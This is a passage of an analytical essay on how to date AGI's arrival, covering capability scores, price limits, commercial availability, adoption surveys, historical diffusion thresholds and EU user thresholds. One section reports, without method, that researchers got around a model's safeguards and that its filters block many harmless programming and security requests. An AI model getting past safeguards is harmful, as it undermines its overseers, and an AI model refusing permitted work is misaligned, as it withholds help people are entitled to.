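*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues had themselves warned that a system could reach 90 percent with no long-term memory and be crippled by "amnesia." The market's threshold largely avoids this problem. Perfect scores on nine abilities total only 90 percent, so to pass 95 a system must also earn more than half the marks for its weakest ability.

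More seriously, a well-educated adult can't do most professional jobs without further training. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out specialist know-how and say their score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI," for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people. The market could therefore count AGI as released when hardly any employer could use it to fill a job.

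The market's rules could also exclude a system that deserved to count. Someone has to announce the score within six months of the release, so a thorough but slow evaluation might come too late. "By" means "before" in this market, so a release in July 2027 would not count as a release by 2027. The market has no price limit.

### Five times the wage

Suppose a job pays $40 an hour and an AI system can produce the same output. LEAP's limit is then $200 an hour (5 × $40), while the contest's is about $40.

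| Cost of the AI for an hour's output | Multiple of the wage | LEAP | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | Too expensive | Too expensive |
| $200 | 5 | Just qualifies | Too expensive |
| $30 | 0.75 | Qualifies | Qualifies |

Few employers would pay $200 for work a person does for $40, except perhaps to get it faster or at night, when nobody qualified is awake. A system that met LEAP's definition of AGI could therefore be on the market for some time before it threatened many wages. How long depends on how fast costs fall. At the pace Newman estimated in 2023, tenfold every two years, a fivefold fall takes about 1.4 years. A system that started at $1,000 would meet LEAP's limit after 1.4 years and the contest's after 2.8, and would reach $30 after about three. Choosing "roughly human cost" instead of "five times" would therefore delay the date by less than a year and a half, unless costs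 fell much more slowly.

The cost of human labor also varies by country and occupation. If the same job pays $8 an hour in another country, LEAP's limit there is $40, and a system that costs $100 an hour would qualify in one country but not the other. A system that costs $1,000 an hour is within the limit for a lawyer who costs $200 an hour but far above it for a clerk who costs $15. Since LEAP's definition covers every desk occupation, whether a system is cheap enough may depend on the worst-paid ones.

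For now, the conditions on ability look much harder to meet than the one on price. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts the average cost of a task in the firm's benchmarks at $6.44 for Neon and $7.76 for the slightly older Gemini 4 Carbon at its full price. At $40 an hour, $6.44 buys a little under ten minutes of a person's time. Under LEAP's more generous limit, Neon would be cheap enough for any task that takes a person two minutes or more. If only half of Neon's results were usable, each usable one would cost $12.88, or about nineteen minutes of a person's time, which is still cheap for professional work. Price could become a bigger obstacle if the first system able to do every desk job needed far more computation than today's models.

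Discounts also complicate a price limit. In September, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at half price, which cut the cost of a task from $3.98 to $1.99, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Under a limit of $3 a task, the same model would have qualified during the promotion and stopped qualifying when it ended. LEAP avoids this by using the cost of inference instead of the price, but usually only the developer knows that cost, while customers can see the price. A workable rule might use the standard price without promotions and add the wages of anyone who has to check the output. Fifteen minutes of checking by a person earning $40 an hour would add $10 to the $30 system, bringing the total to $40.

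### On sale to whom?

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon above every other model on 28 October, when it was "not yet publicly available" and only selected users had access. Cybersecurity defenders got access first, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*. On 10 November, Google opened the model to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month in the United States. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced that it was available to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers." Subscribers could use Carbon in Google Search only if they were adults in a supported country, and they faced daily limits.

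Carbon became available on either date, depending on what "available" means. The Manifold rule could be satisfied in October if the selected users counted as customers. LEAP's panelists would have to decide for themselves. A reasonable convention is that a system becomes commercially available when a customer with no special status can buy it at a published price, which for Carbon was 10 November. The 13-day delay hardly matters to a forecast measured in years, but Google chose its length, and a developer with a more dangerous system might restrict it to selected users for much longer.

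Governments can also decide who may buy. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff too, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

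The government restored access in stages. It approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fable's customers got it back on 1 July. Also in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI agreed to limit the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a de facto licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Anyone forecasting when AGI will go on sale in the United States now has to consider what officials will allow as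 well as what researchers can build.

A further problem is that the two Claude models are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's filters block a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the filters to block many harmless requests too, and after June they flagged even more routine programming work. Even if the underlying model could outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation, the version on general sale might still fail LEAP's test, because it would refuse much of a security analyst's job. Only chosen partners would have access to the version that could do that job. LEAP's panel would have to decide whether a system is the trained model or the product that customers receive. A test of commercial arrival should measure the product, since that is all a customer can buy.

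Some forecasts do not require the AI to be sold. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja makes a prediction about "drop-in remote AI workers" by the end of 2027 that counts such workers even if a company uses them only internally. Including internal use makes sense for someone worried about what an AI company could do with many AI workers, but it makes the prediction harder to settle because outsiders may have no way of knowing that the workers exist.

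An internal system could also have large commercial effects. If its developer kept it private and sold only the chip designs it produced, the system itself would not be available to customers. If the developer instead took on legal work from anyone at $30 an hour and had the system do all of it, clients could set the tasks and buy as many hours as they liked. The system would then in effect be on the market, even though clients had no login.

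### Can arrival be reversed?

Fable 5 was on sale for three days, withdrawn for nineteen and then put back on sale. If it had been AGI, its release date under the Manifold market's rule would have been 9 June, because the rule uses the first date of access regardless of any later withdrawal. LEAP asked whether panelists would agree that a commercially available system exists, so a vote in the third week of June, when Fable 5 was off sale, might well have gone differently from one in July, when it was back.

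Separating the first sale from continued availability resolves the confusion. A product can stop being available, but its first sale still happened. Airlines sold supersonic flights on Concorde from 1976 until 2003, so we can say that supersonic travel arrived commercially and then went away. AGI could also leave the market after it arrives.

Someone who wants a single arrival date could require a minimum period on sale, say ninety days without interruption. For Fable 5, the count would have restarted on 1 July and finished on 29 September, and the arrival could then be backdated to 1 July. The length of the period is arbitrary, but it would prevent a three-day release from settling a question that bets or policies may depend on. The requirement would matter less for a model whose weights anyone could download, because people would still have their copies if a government banned further sales.

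Even with a minimum period, a developer can still choose the date. Aguilera Briones argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, which affects company valuations and regulation. Under LEAP, an independent institute sets the definition and a panel decides whether it has been met, which is better than letting a chief executive announce it. But the panel has nothing to vote on until a developer decides to sell. A company could avoid the label by keeping its best system in-house, or seek it by rushing out a limited product.

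### One customer is enough

The main advantage of availability as a threshold is that outsiders can date it from a release notice and a price list, without surveying the system's users. Any customer can also check the developer's claims by trying the system on real work. Once a system is on general sale, the developer is no longer holding it back, so any remaining delay in its use must come from customers, regulators or a shortage of capacity.

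That shortage could be severe. A system could meet both of LEAP's conditions and cost $30 an hour, but its developer might have enough processors for only 10,000 copies. Running day and night, they would supply 87.6 million hours of work a year, about as much as 44,000 full-time employees. LEAP's panel could properly vote that AGI existed even if one bank had bought all those hours and everyone else was on a waiting list.

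## What counts as regular use, and a share of whom

If one bank buys every hour of an AGI's work, the system is on the market but hardly in common use. Anyone who wants arrival to mean common use needs a threshold, such as "when 30 percent use it". That phrase has no definite meaning until somebody settles four things:

1. The system. "AI" may mean one chatbot, any generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request), or machine learning of every kind, down to the spam filter in an email account.
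2. The frequency. A person may count as a user after one try in a year, or only after using the system every week or every working day.
3. The group. The 30 percent may be of all people, adults, people with jobs, firms or tasks.
4. The weighting. In an average over firms, a bakery with three staff may count as much as a supermarket chain with 100,000, or each may count in proportion to its staff.

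### Eighteen, 41 and 78 percent

US figures for late 2025 vary widely with the definition of use and the group measured. Allen (2026) compared three surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff note. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and about 78 percent of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

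The 18 percent comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks and gets about 20,000 replies. The 41 percent comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which a group of economists runs online with 5,000 to 6,000 people. The 78 percent and a lower figure for large language models alone come from an Atlanta Fed survey of business executives, which had 1,032 replies.

| Share | System | Frequency | Group | Weighting |
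|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 percent | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | Firms | Each firm counts once |
| 41 percent | Generative AI, for work | None stated | People with jobs, aged 18 to 64 | Each worker counts once |
| 54 percent | Large language models | None stated | Firms | By number of employees |
| 78 percent | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | None stated | Firms | By number of employees |

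All of these can be true at once because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of American firms but provide only 27 percent of jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of firms but provide 56 percent of jobs, and they are the most likely to use AI.

A hypothetical town has 99 shops with four workers each and one retailer with 1,104, for a total of 100 firms and 1,500 workers. The retailer and 17 of the shops adopt AI. Those firms make up 18 percent of all firms but employ 1,172 people, or 78 percent of workers. If everyone in the 17 shops and 547 of the retailer's staff use AI, there are 615 users, or 41 percent of workers.

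The actual gap is harder to explain by firm size alone. If every American firm with 50 or more employees had adopted AI, and just enough smaller ones to bring the total to 18 percent of firms, about 77 percent of employees would work at adopters, based on the size distribution that Allen gives. So size could explain the whole gap only if practically every larger firm had adopted AI, which seems unlikely.

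The wording of the questions must explain some of the remaining difference. An executive could say yes to the Atlanta Fed because the firm used robots or machine learning for data processing, so a warehouse with robot arms and no chatbot would count. The Census Bureau originally asked about AI "in producing goods or services" because it wanted to capture significant use, and Allen suspects that firms may still read its question that way. In November 2025 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". Reported adoption in manufacturing jumped by 7.5 percentage points, or 159 percent, which implies a rise from roughly 5 percent to 12 percent. That is surely too large to come from increased use alone in a few weeks.

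Survey results also depend on who answers. About a tenth of the Census Bureau's respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Senior executives are better placed to know, but they may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

The gap between 54 and 41 percent is easier to understand, because when an executive reports that a firm uses language models, all its employees count, including those who have never used one. Some workers also use AI without telling their employer, which raises only the 41 percent figure, though Allen doubts that this still makes much difference.

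"Labor force" normally includes people who are looking for work, but the 41 percent comes from a question about work that was asked only of people with jobs. With unemployment at 4.5 percent, including the unemployed would lower the figure to about 39 percent. The Atlanta Fed surveys firms, so the 78 percent presumably leaves out most soldiers and civil servants.

A rule that AI arrives "when half of American business uses it" would therefore have been met in 2025 if firms are weighted by employment, but far from met if each firm counts once. Counting each firm once is better for seeing whether small firms are falling behind, while weighting by employment is better for estimating how many workers have access to AI.

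### How often is regular?

In August 2026, 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 percent used it at least a few times a week, and 16 percent used it daily (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Six months earlier, the figures were 50, 28 and 13 percent (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, 2026). A threshold of half of all employees had therefore been met by February if use a few times a year is enough, but the share using AI daily in August was less than a third of that threshold.

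In the Real-Time Population Survey, most workers who say they use generative AI for their jobs had used it in the previous week, whereas in Gallup's data many use AI only a few times a year or month. In November 2025, 40.7 percent of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2 percent had used it in the previous week, and 12 percent had used it every day that week. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Gallup's answer options include "a few times a year", but the Real-Time Population Survey's question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and someone who has tried a chatbot twice since January might well say no.

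For chatbots, weekly use is a sensible minimum because it leaves out people who tried one and lost interest. But how often people use a tool is a poor guide to how much it matters to them. Many people use tax software once a year and would struggle without it. A weekly minimum would exclude a small firm that used an AGI only to prepare its annual accounts, but include a student who only asked it for jokes each morning.

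### Tasks and hours

A daily user may also use AI for only a small part of the job. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured use task by task through their Real-Time Population Survey. They identified each worker's occupation, looked up its ten most important tasks in a government database, and asked which of these the worker did and which of those generative AI regularly helped with.

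By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for work. Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In about four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used it. Use ranged from 5 percent of animal caretakers to 87 percent of computer and information research scientists. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI by most of the people who perform them. The share was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61 percent, and was zero for driving trucks.

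The share of workers who use AI can be higher for an occupation than for any of its tasks, because a worker who uses AI for one task counts as a user. Suppose a job has five tasks, and a different fifth of the workers use AI for each. Every worker is then a user, although each uses AI for only one of the five tasks. Task-level shares also count people, so a researcher who uses AI to summarize one report in fifty counts as much as one who uses it to summarize them all.

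Hours of use come closer than the share of workers who use AI to measuring how much it matters at work. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, put adoption among American workers in the mid-to-high 30 percent range at the end of 2025. About a third of users used it every weekday, and the median user spent five hours a week with it. If 37 out of 100 workers use AI for five hours each in a 40-hour week, that makes 185 of 4,000 hours, or less than 5 percent of working time. This estimate is rough, since a few very heavy users would raise the average above the median.

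Hours of use are a poor measure of how much work AI does. A programmer may get a week's worth of code out of one hour, or waste the hour on a bug that the AI introduced. Bick and colleagues found that among people who used generative AI for work, the average time spent using it was flat between November 2024 and May 2026, although the models became far more capable. Time spent may even fall as systems improve, just as a manager spends less time supervising a good employee than a bad one. If AGI needed little supervision, a threshold in hours of use might become harder to reach as the technology got better.

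### The world's weekly users

The broadest international estimate comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates that 17.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product during the first quarter of 2026. It bases this on its own anonymized usage data, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. Coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

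Microsoft put AI adoption among the world's working-age population at 18.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The share was 28.8 percent in the Global North and 16.2 percent in the Global South. The United States was at 33.0 percent, and the United Arab Emirates had the highest share of any country, at 70.1 percent.

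One use in the period is enough to count, but people who repeat the 17.8 percent figure often forget this. Enterprise DNA's *1 in 6 Workers Use AI Daily, but the Adoption Gap Widens* (2026) presents it as daily use by workers. This changes both the frequency and the group, since people of working age include students, the unemployed and parents at home. Even Gallup switches groups when it reports that 49 percent of employees say their organization has integrated AI, and a few lines later writes of 49 percent of organizations. Those two shares can be very different, as the earlier case of the 18 and 78 percent showed.

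Measurement errors remain even when definitions are careful. For the United States, Microsoft's 33.0 percent and the 62 percent that Bick and colleagues found in May 2026 cover the same quarter, nearly the same ages, and use of generative AI for any purpose, yet the second figure is almost twice the first. Microsoft has to infer much of what happens on devices that don't run its software. Bick and colleagues rely on self-reports from people recruited online, although their figures for ChatGPT agree closely with other surveys, including one that sampled home addresses at random. The United States would have passed a threshold of 50 percent of adults on Bick and colleagues' measure but missed it by a wide margin on Microsoft's.

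OpenAI publishes counts of users instead of shares. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* defines an active user as someone who sent at least one message in the seven days before the start of the month. Someone who used ChatGPT every day until the 20th and then stopped for the rest of the month would not be in the next count. The data also leave out users under 18.

In late July 2026, AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported that OpenAI had passed a billion active users. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by early December it had about 1.2 billion weekly users, including over 100 million paying subscribers. In a world of roughly 8.2 billion people, the weekly users are about 15 percent of the population and the subscribers a little over 1 percent.

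These counts are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. There are roughly 5.3 billion people between 15 and 64, so Microsoft's 18.8 percent is about a billion users of all generative AI products. A month after the quarter ended, OpenAI reported more users than that for its own products. Some ChatGPT users are over 64, and OpenAI may count people with both work and private accounts twice. But many other people use only a rival product, so Microsoft's estimate is probably too low, or OpenAI's count includes many duplicates.

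A count of users can also miss growth in how much each person uses AI. People send about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026).

All of these figures measure the use of AI in general, mostly chatbots and, in some of the business surveys, older kinds of machine learning. None measures the use of AGI. They also don't separate GPT-6 Astra from the weaker models that many people use, so even someone who agrees with Huang that Astra is AGI can't work out its share from them.

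### The overnight upgrade

Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, and its developer replaces the model behind it with one that passes a widely accepted test of AGI. Within a week, about 12 percent of humanity would have used AGI, which meets a threshold of 10 percent, even though people would still be using the chatbot for the same things as before, such as asking for recipes.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million conversations, which were dominated by everyday tasks such as looking for information and practical guidance.

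These people are arguably using AGI even if they ask it only easy questions. Counting them makes sense if the aim is to find out how many people have access to AGI. But the threshold then adds almost nothing to the requirement that AGI be commercially available, since the developer meets it by releasing the model. The usual objection to counting deployment also applies, because a startup with no customers might need years to reach 10 percent of humanity with the same model.

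Developers seldom give everyone their best model. If OpenAI gave such an upgrade only to its subscribers, the share would be about 1 percent of humanity instead of 15. A developer might also save money by sending easy questions, such as requests for recipes, to a smaller model, so they would never reach the AGI. A threshold should therefore count only the people whose requests the new model answers.

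This would not be enough if the new model answered everyone. A stricter rule would count only use that needs the new ability. An auditor could run a sample of requests through the old model and have judges decide whether its answers would have been good enough. If 3 percent of users sent at least one request a week that the old model failed, the count would fall from one billion users to 30 million.

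The comparison needs a fixed baseline. If each month's model is only slightly better than the last, few requests will ever require the newest one, even when most would have been too hard for the models of two years before. An auditor could pick one old model and use it for every comparison, much as LEAP always uses the professionals of 2025.

A harder problem is that no single request needs *general* intelligence, because a specialist could handle each one, whether it is a translation or a proof. Generality matters when one customer wants an unpredictable mixture of things from one system, as an employer does from an office manager. The auditor would therefore have to replay a month or more of a customer's requests and check whether the old model could have handled them all. This test is closer to what people mean by AGI, but it would be slow and expensive, and customers might not want anyone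 reading their correspondence.

Counting delegated tasks would be easier, and it would capture a very large change in programming that the share of users misses. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, Microsoft reports that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) involving AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026, about 28-fold. The share of the world's working-age population using generative AI rose only from 15.1 percent in the first half of 2025 to 17.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

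But one pull request may correct a typo and another may rewrite a payment system, and anyone who wanted a higher count could split a big change into ten small ones. Weighting each task by how long a person would have needed for it would reduce this problem. Suppose that each week 990 million of the billion users get help with a task that would have taken them five minutes, and the other 10 million each hand over 20 hours of work. The first group accounts for 82.5 million hours and the second for 200 million, so 1 percent of the users account for about 71 percent of the work. Roughly 3.5 billion people have jobs, and at 40 hours a week they work 140 billion hours. The AGI would then have reached 12 percent of humanity while doing the equivalent of 0.2 percent of the world's paid work.

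The hours can also be inflated. An AGI could write a 300-page market study for a café that would never have paid a person for one, and the estimate would count it as several weeks of work even if nobody read it.

A reasonable compromise is to count only people who, in a given week, give an AI at least one job that would take a skilled person a full day, and then use the result. Asking for recipes would not count, and neither would the café's study if nobody read it. The rule would miss some short but valuable work, such as a diagnosis that takes a specialist ten minutes. It would also require records of what customers did with the results, which are much harder to get than a list of active accounts.

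### Agents and software that nobody opens

Definitions of a user assume a person operating a tool directly, so they fit poorly with agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) reports a Microsoft survey in which 32 percent of India's AI users employed agents in multi-step workflows, double the global average. That puts the global average at about 16 percent of AI users, not of workers. If half of a country's workers used AI, and 16 percent of those employed agents this way, they would make up 8 percent of its workers. Microsoft sells such agents, so the survey's figures deserve some caution.

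Faisal reports that in December 2026 OpenAI was rolling out an always-on agent called Dots to its paying users. Suppose someone asks such an agent in January to handle all their bills and insurance claims, and it does so until June without further instructions. If an active user is someone who has sent a message in the past seven days, this customer stops being one after a week, even though the agent works for them every day. An employee who runs 200 agents also counts as only one user, though the agents may do more work than everyone else in the building. If some of those agents buy services from other companies' agents, it isn't obvious that the buyer counts as a user.

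Other AI is built into software that people use for something else. Bick and colleagues note that people may not think of automatic writing suggestions, for example, when asked whether they use generative AI. They therefore treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. Surveys will miss more users as companies build AI more smoothly into their products. Usage data can help only if whoever collects them can observe what happens inside the product.

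A bank might have an AGI decide 50,000 loan applications a month, supervised by 40 employees. The bank has 10 million customers, most of whom don't know the system exists. The AGI has 40 users if users are the people who knowingly operate it, 50,000 a month if they are the people whose applications it decides, and 10 million if they are the customers of a business that relies on it. A survey of firms would count the bank as one user. A threshold based on decisions instead of users would avoid this choice, because the AGI decides 50,000 applications a month under any of these definitions.

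## Shares used to date earlier technologies and to trigger laws

Economists and marketing researchers have used shares and sales to date the arrival of technologies since at least the 1950s, and European law now imposes duties based on numbers of users. These rules show how people have picked a number and what they needed it for, though none was written for AGI.

### Small shares as starting dates

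The classic case is hybrid corn, which breeders make by crossing inbred lines and which yields roughly 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn. American farmers adopted it at very different times. In Iowa, hybrids rose from 6 percent of corn acreage in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940, when farmers in Georgia had barely started. For his doctoral thesis, the economist Zvi Griliches set out to explain these differences (*Hybrid Corn*, 1957). He collected the yearly percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each. He could then describe each region with three numbers: when growth began, how fast it went, and its ceiling, the highest share hybrids would reach.

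A curve of this kind never reaches zero, however far back it is traced, so it has no beginning. Griliches admitted that there was "no unique way" to define the starting date and chose the point at which a region planted hybrids on 10 percent of its ceiling acreage. Iowa, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reached that point in about 1936. Louisiana's ceiling was only 53 percent, so it needed hybrids on 5.3 percent of its corn land, which it had by about 1945. Georgia followed in 1948.

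He dated the availability of hybrids by when their share of use reached 10 percent, which he took as a sign that they had left the experimental stage and that farmers could buy good seed in commercial quantities. He needed such a date because southern farmers seemed slow to adopt hybrids, and he thought it made no sense to blame them before checking whether they had any to buy. Mostly they did not, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each area to suit its growing season, and the South had no satisfactory ones until the mid-1940s.

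One problem with dating arrival from the first sale is that the sale can evidently be so small that an expert in the same business overlooks it. Hybrid seed first went on sale in Iowa in 1924, but in March 1925 Henry Wallace, who founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed a year later, wrote that no seed company, farmer or experiment station had any to sell. If general sale at a published price counted as arrival, as suggested earlier for Gemini 4 Carbon, hybrid corn might have arrived in Iowa up to twelve years before Griliches's date.

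Griliches also checked his 10 percent threshold against official yield trials, which he used to find the first year hybrids clearly beat ordinary corn in each area. The two methods put the areas in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and the 10 percent date came about two years after the date from the trials. Using 1 or 5 percent instead hardly changed his results.

If a lower threshold makes every region's date a few years earlier, Iowa still comes before Georgia, and Griliches's explanation of the order still holds. But a shift of a few years matters to a forecaster who wants to know which year AGI will arrive.

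The rule has two other weaknesses. First, a region with plenty of seed but farmers who were slow to adopt it would reach 10 percent late and look like a region without seed, which is why the yield trials are an important check. Second, Griliches could estimate the ceilings only because the spread of hybrids was already far advanced. He plotted the data on special graph paper and adjusted each ceiling until the points fell roughly on a straight line. Three years later, in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) described the rule as 10 percent of a region's corn acreage, without mentioning the ceiling. The two versions are identical in Iowa, but in Louisiana the simpler one puts the start about a year and a half later, according to the curve in the thesis.

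Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) use a much lower number in *General Purpose Technologies*, a study of inventions, such as electricity and computers, that change both households and most kinds of business. They needed a starting date for each era, and famous events suggested conflicting dates. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and a large power station opened in New York in 1882, but the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls did not start up until 1894. A mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election, nearly two decades before Intel's first microprocessor in 1971.

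Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of an era to the year the technology reaches 1 percent diffusion in the median sector. For electricity, they measured electric motors' share of horsepower in 15 manufacturing industries. For computers, they measured the share of computer equipment and software in the capital stock of 62 sectors. The rule gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers, the same years that the Niagara Falls hydroelectric plant and the microprocessor appeared. They leave open whether 1 percent is the "right" figure, but defend it as a common standard for both eras.

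The two 1 percent shares are less comparable than they sound. Total horsepower includes only sources of power, such as motors, steam engines and water wheels, whereas the capital stock includes computers, buildings, vehicles and everything else a firm owns. An insurance company could give every clerk a terminal and still have most of its capital in its head office. One percent of capital may therefore mark a much later stage of adoption than 1 percent of horsepower.

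The 1894 date for the median industry reaching 1 percent is also an estimate. Jovanovic and Rousseau got it by drawing a straight line between figures about ten years apart. Adoption usually speeds up in its early years, so the true date was probably somewhat later. They also say their dates would not change much if they used adoption by households, which is hard to believe for computers, since nobody sold a personal computer until 1974.

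The best part of the rule is its use of the median, which reaches 1 percent only when about half the sectors have. A few early adopters could have raised an average to 1 percent. By 1975, six of the 62 sectors already had more than 5 percent of their capital in computers and software, while some others did not adopt them substantially until after 1985.

### A jump in sales

Marketing researchers have mostly looked for a change in growth instead of a fixed share. Sales of a new household product tend to stay low for years and then jump, by more than 400 percent on average. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, set out to date this "takeoff" and studied 31 consumer durables, according to a later paper. They did so because most managers they spoke to expected steady growth and had little idea that a takeoff might be coming, so they could easily have given up on a product a year too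 early.

Golder and Tellis's rule compares each year's percentage growth with sales at the start of that year. A product that goes from 1,000 units to 3,000 has tripled its sales, but a few new shops could account for that. When sales are already at half a million, a much smaller percentage increase may be a real change. They therefore set a growth threshold for each level of starting sales, used the same thresholds for every product, and dated take-off to the first year in which growth crossed the threshold. The rule identified take-off correctly in more than 90 percent of the categories.

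Golder and Tellis found that 16 products introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after introduction, when the price had fallen to 63 percent of its original level and market penetration was 1.7 percent. They did not use the penetration figure to decide when take-off happened, so the study does not set a threshold of about 2 percent, although some people remember it that way. Because the figure is an average over 16 products, it also doesn't show that a particular new product is safe once it passes 2 percent.

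*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) covers both industrial and consumer products, and treats the first commercial sale and the sales take-off as separate events. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) reports that people conceived of the personal computer in the 1950s and had the technology to build it in the 1960s, but it first went on sale in 1974. Sales took off eight years later, in 1982, when they grew by 291 percent to more than 3 million.

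Bayus and colleagues also list the years between first sale and take-off for 30 markets. The gap ranges from two years for compact disc players to 37 for electric blankets, with a mean of about 14 and a median of ten. It averages about 19 years for the 15 products first sold before 1946 and about nine for the 15 later ones. Golder and Tellis found a similar drop, from 18 years before the Second World War to six after it.

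A fixed share would have been a poor test of take-off in these markets. Before take-off, annual car sales averaged 0.3 percent of the highest level Bayus and colleagues observed, while turbojet engine sales averaged 36 percent. Turbojets had only a few possible buyers, and one large order could make up much of a year's sales. If AGI were sold mainly to a few dozen governments and giant companies, its sales might look more like those of turbojets than those of consumer products.

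The researchers disagree about what causes a take-off. Golder and Tellis emphasize falling prices. Agarwal and Bayus argue that the first versions of a product are primitive and that sales take off once new firms enter and improve it. The 2007 paper adds that rapid price cuts may delay take-off because they discourage firms from entering. If price is the main cause, a price limit such as the one in LEAP's definition is a sensible warning sign of commercial arrival. If entry is the main cause, the number of companies selling comparable systems might be more informative.

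MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* notes that the 30 innovations Agarwal and Bayus analyzed all led to successful new markets. More accurate take-off dates for those innovations would still not show how often a product goes on sale, attracts some customers and then disappears. Concorde, for example, never had a sharp rise in sales, so it would presumably not have been included.

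### Reach in European law

Lawmakers, by contrast, use thresholds so that a company knows whether a duty applies to it. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or roughly one person in ten, as Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026) explains. These services must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and damage to elections. The law singles out services this large because they can do a lot of harm. When the European Commission added three more services to this group in August 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the closer scrutiny was "in line with their large impact on our citizens and society", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

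The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes ChatGPT, one of the three services, as a "Very Large Online Search Engine" and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

In the count behind this decision, anyone who uses the service at least once in the period is an active "recipient", as Gülen (2025) explains in *ChatGPT search hits 41 million monthly active users in Europe*. But OpenAI counts only people who use ChatGPT's online search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, call these people "only a slice" of its European users, since a chatbot can answer many questions without searching the web.

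Companies count their own users and publish a six-month average. ChatGPT search averaged 11.2 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. OpenAI's next figure, published in October 2025, was 120.4 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

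Averaging protects a service from heavy duties after one unusually busy month, but it also means the law applies late to services that grow quickly. Suppose an AGI service has no European users for three months and then 60 million in each of the next three. Its six-month average is 30 million, so it stays below the threshold even though its current audience is well above it.

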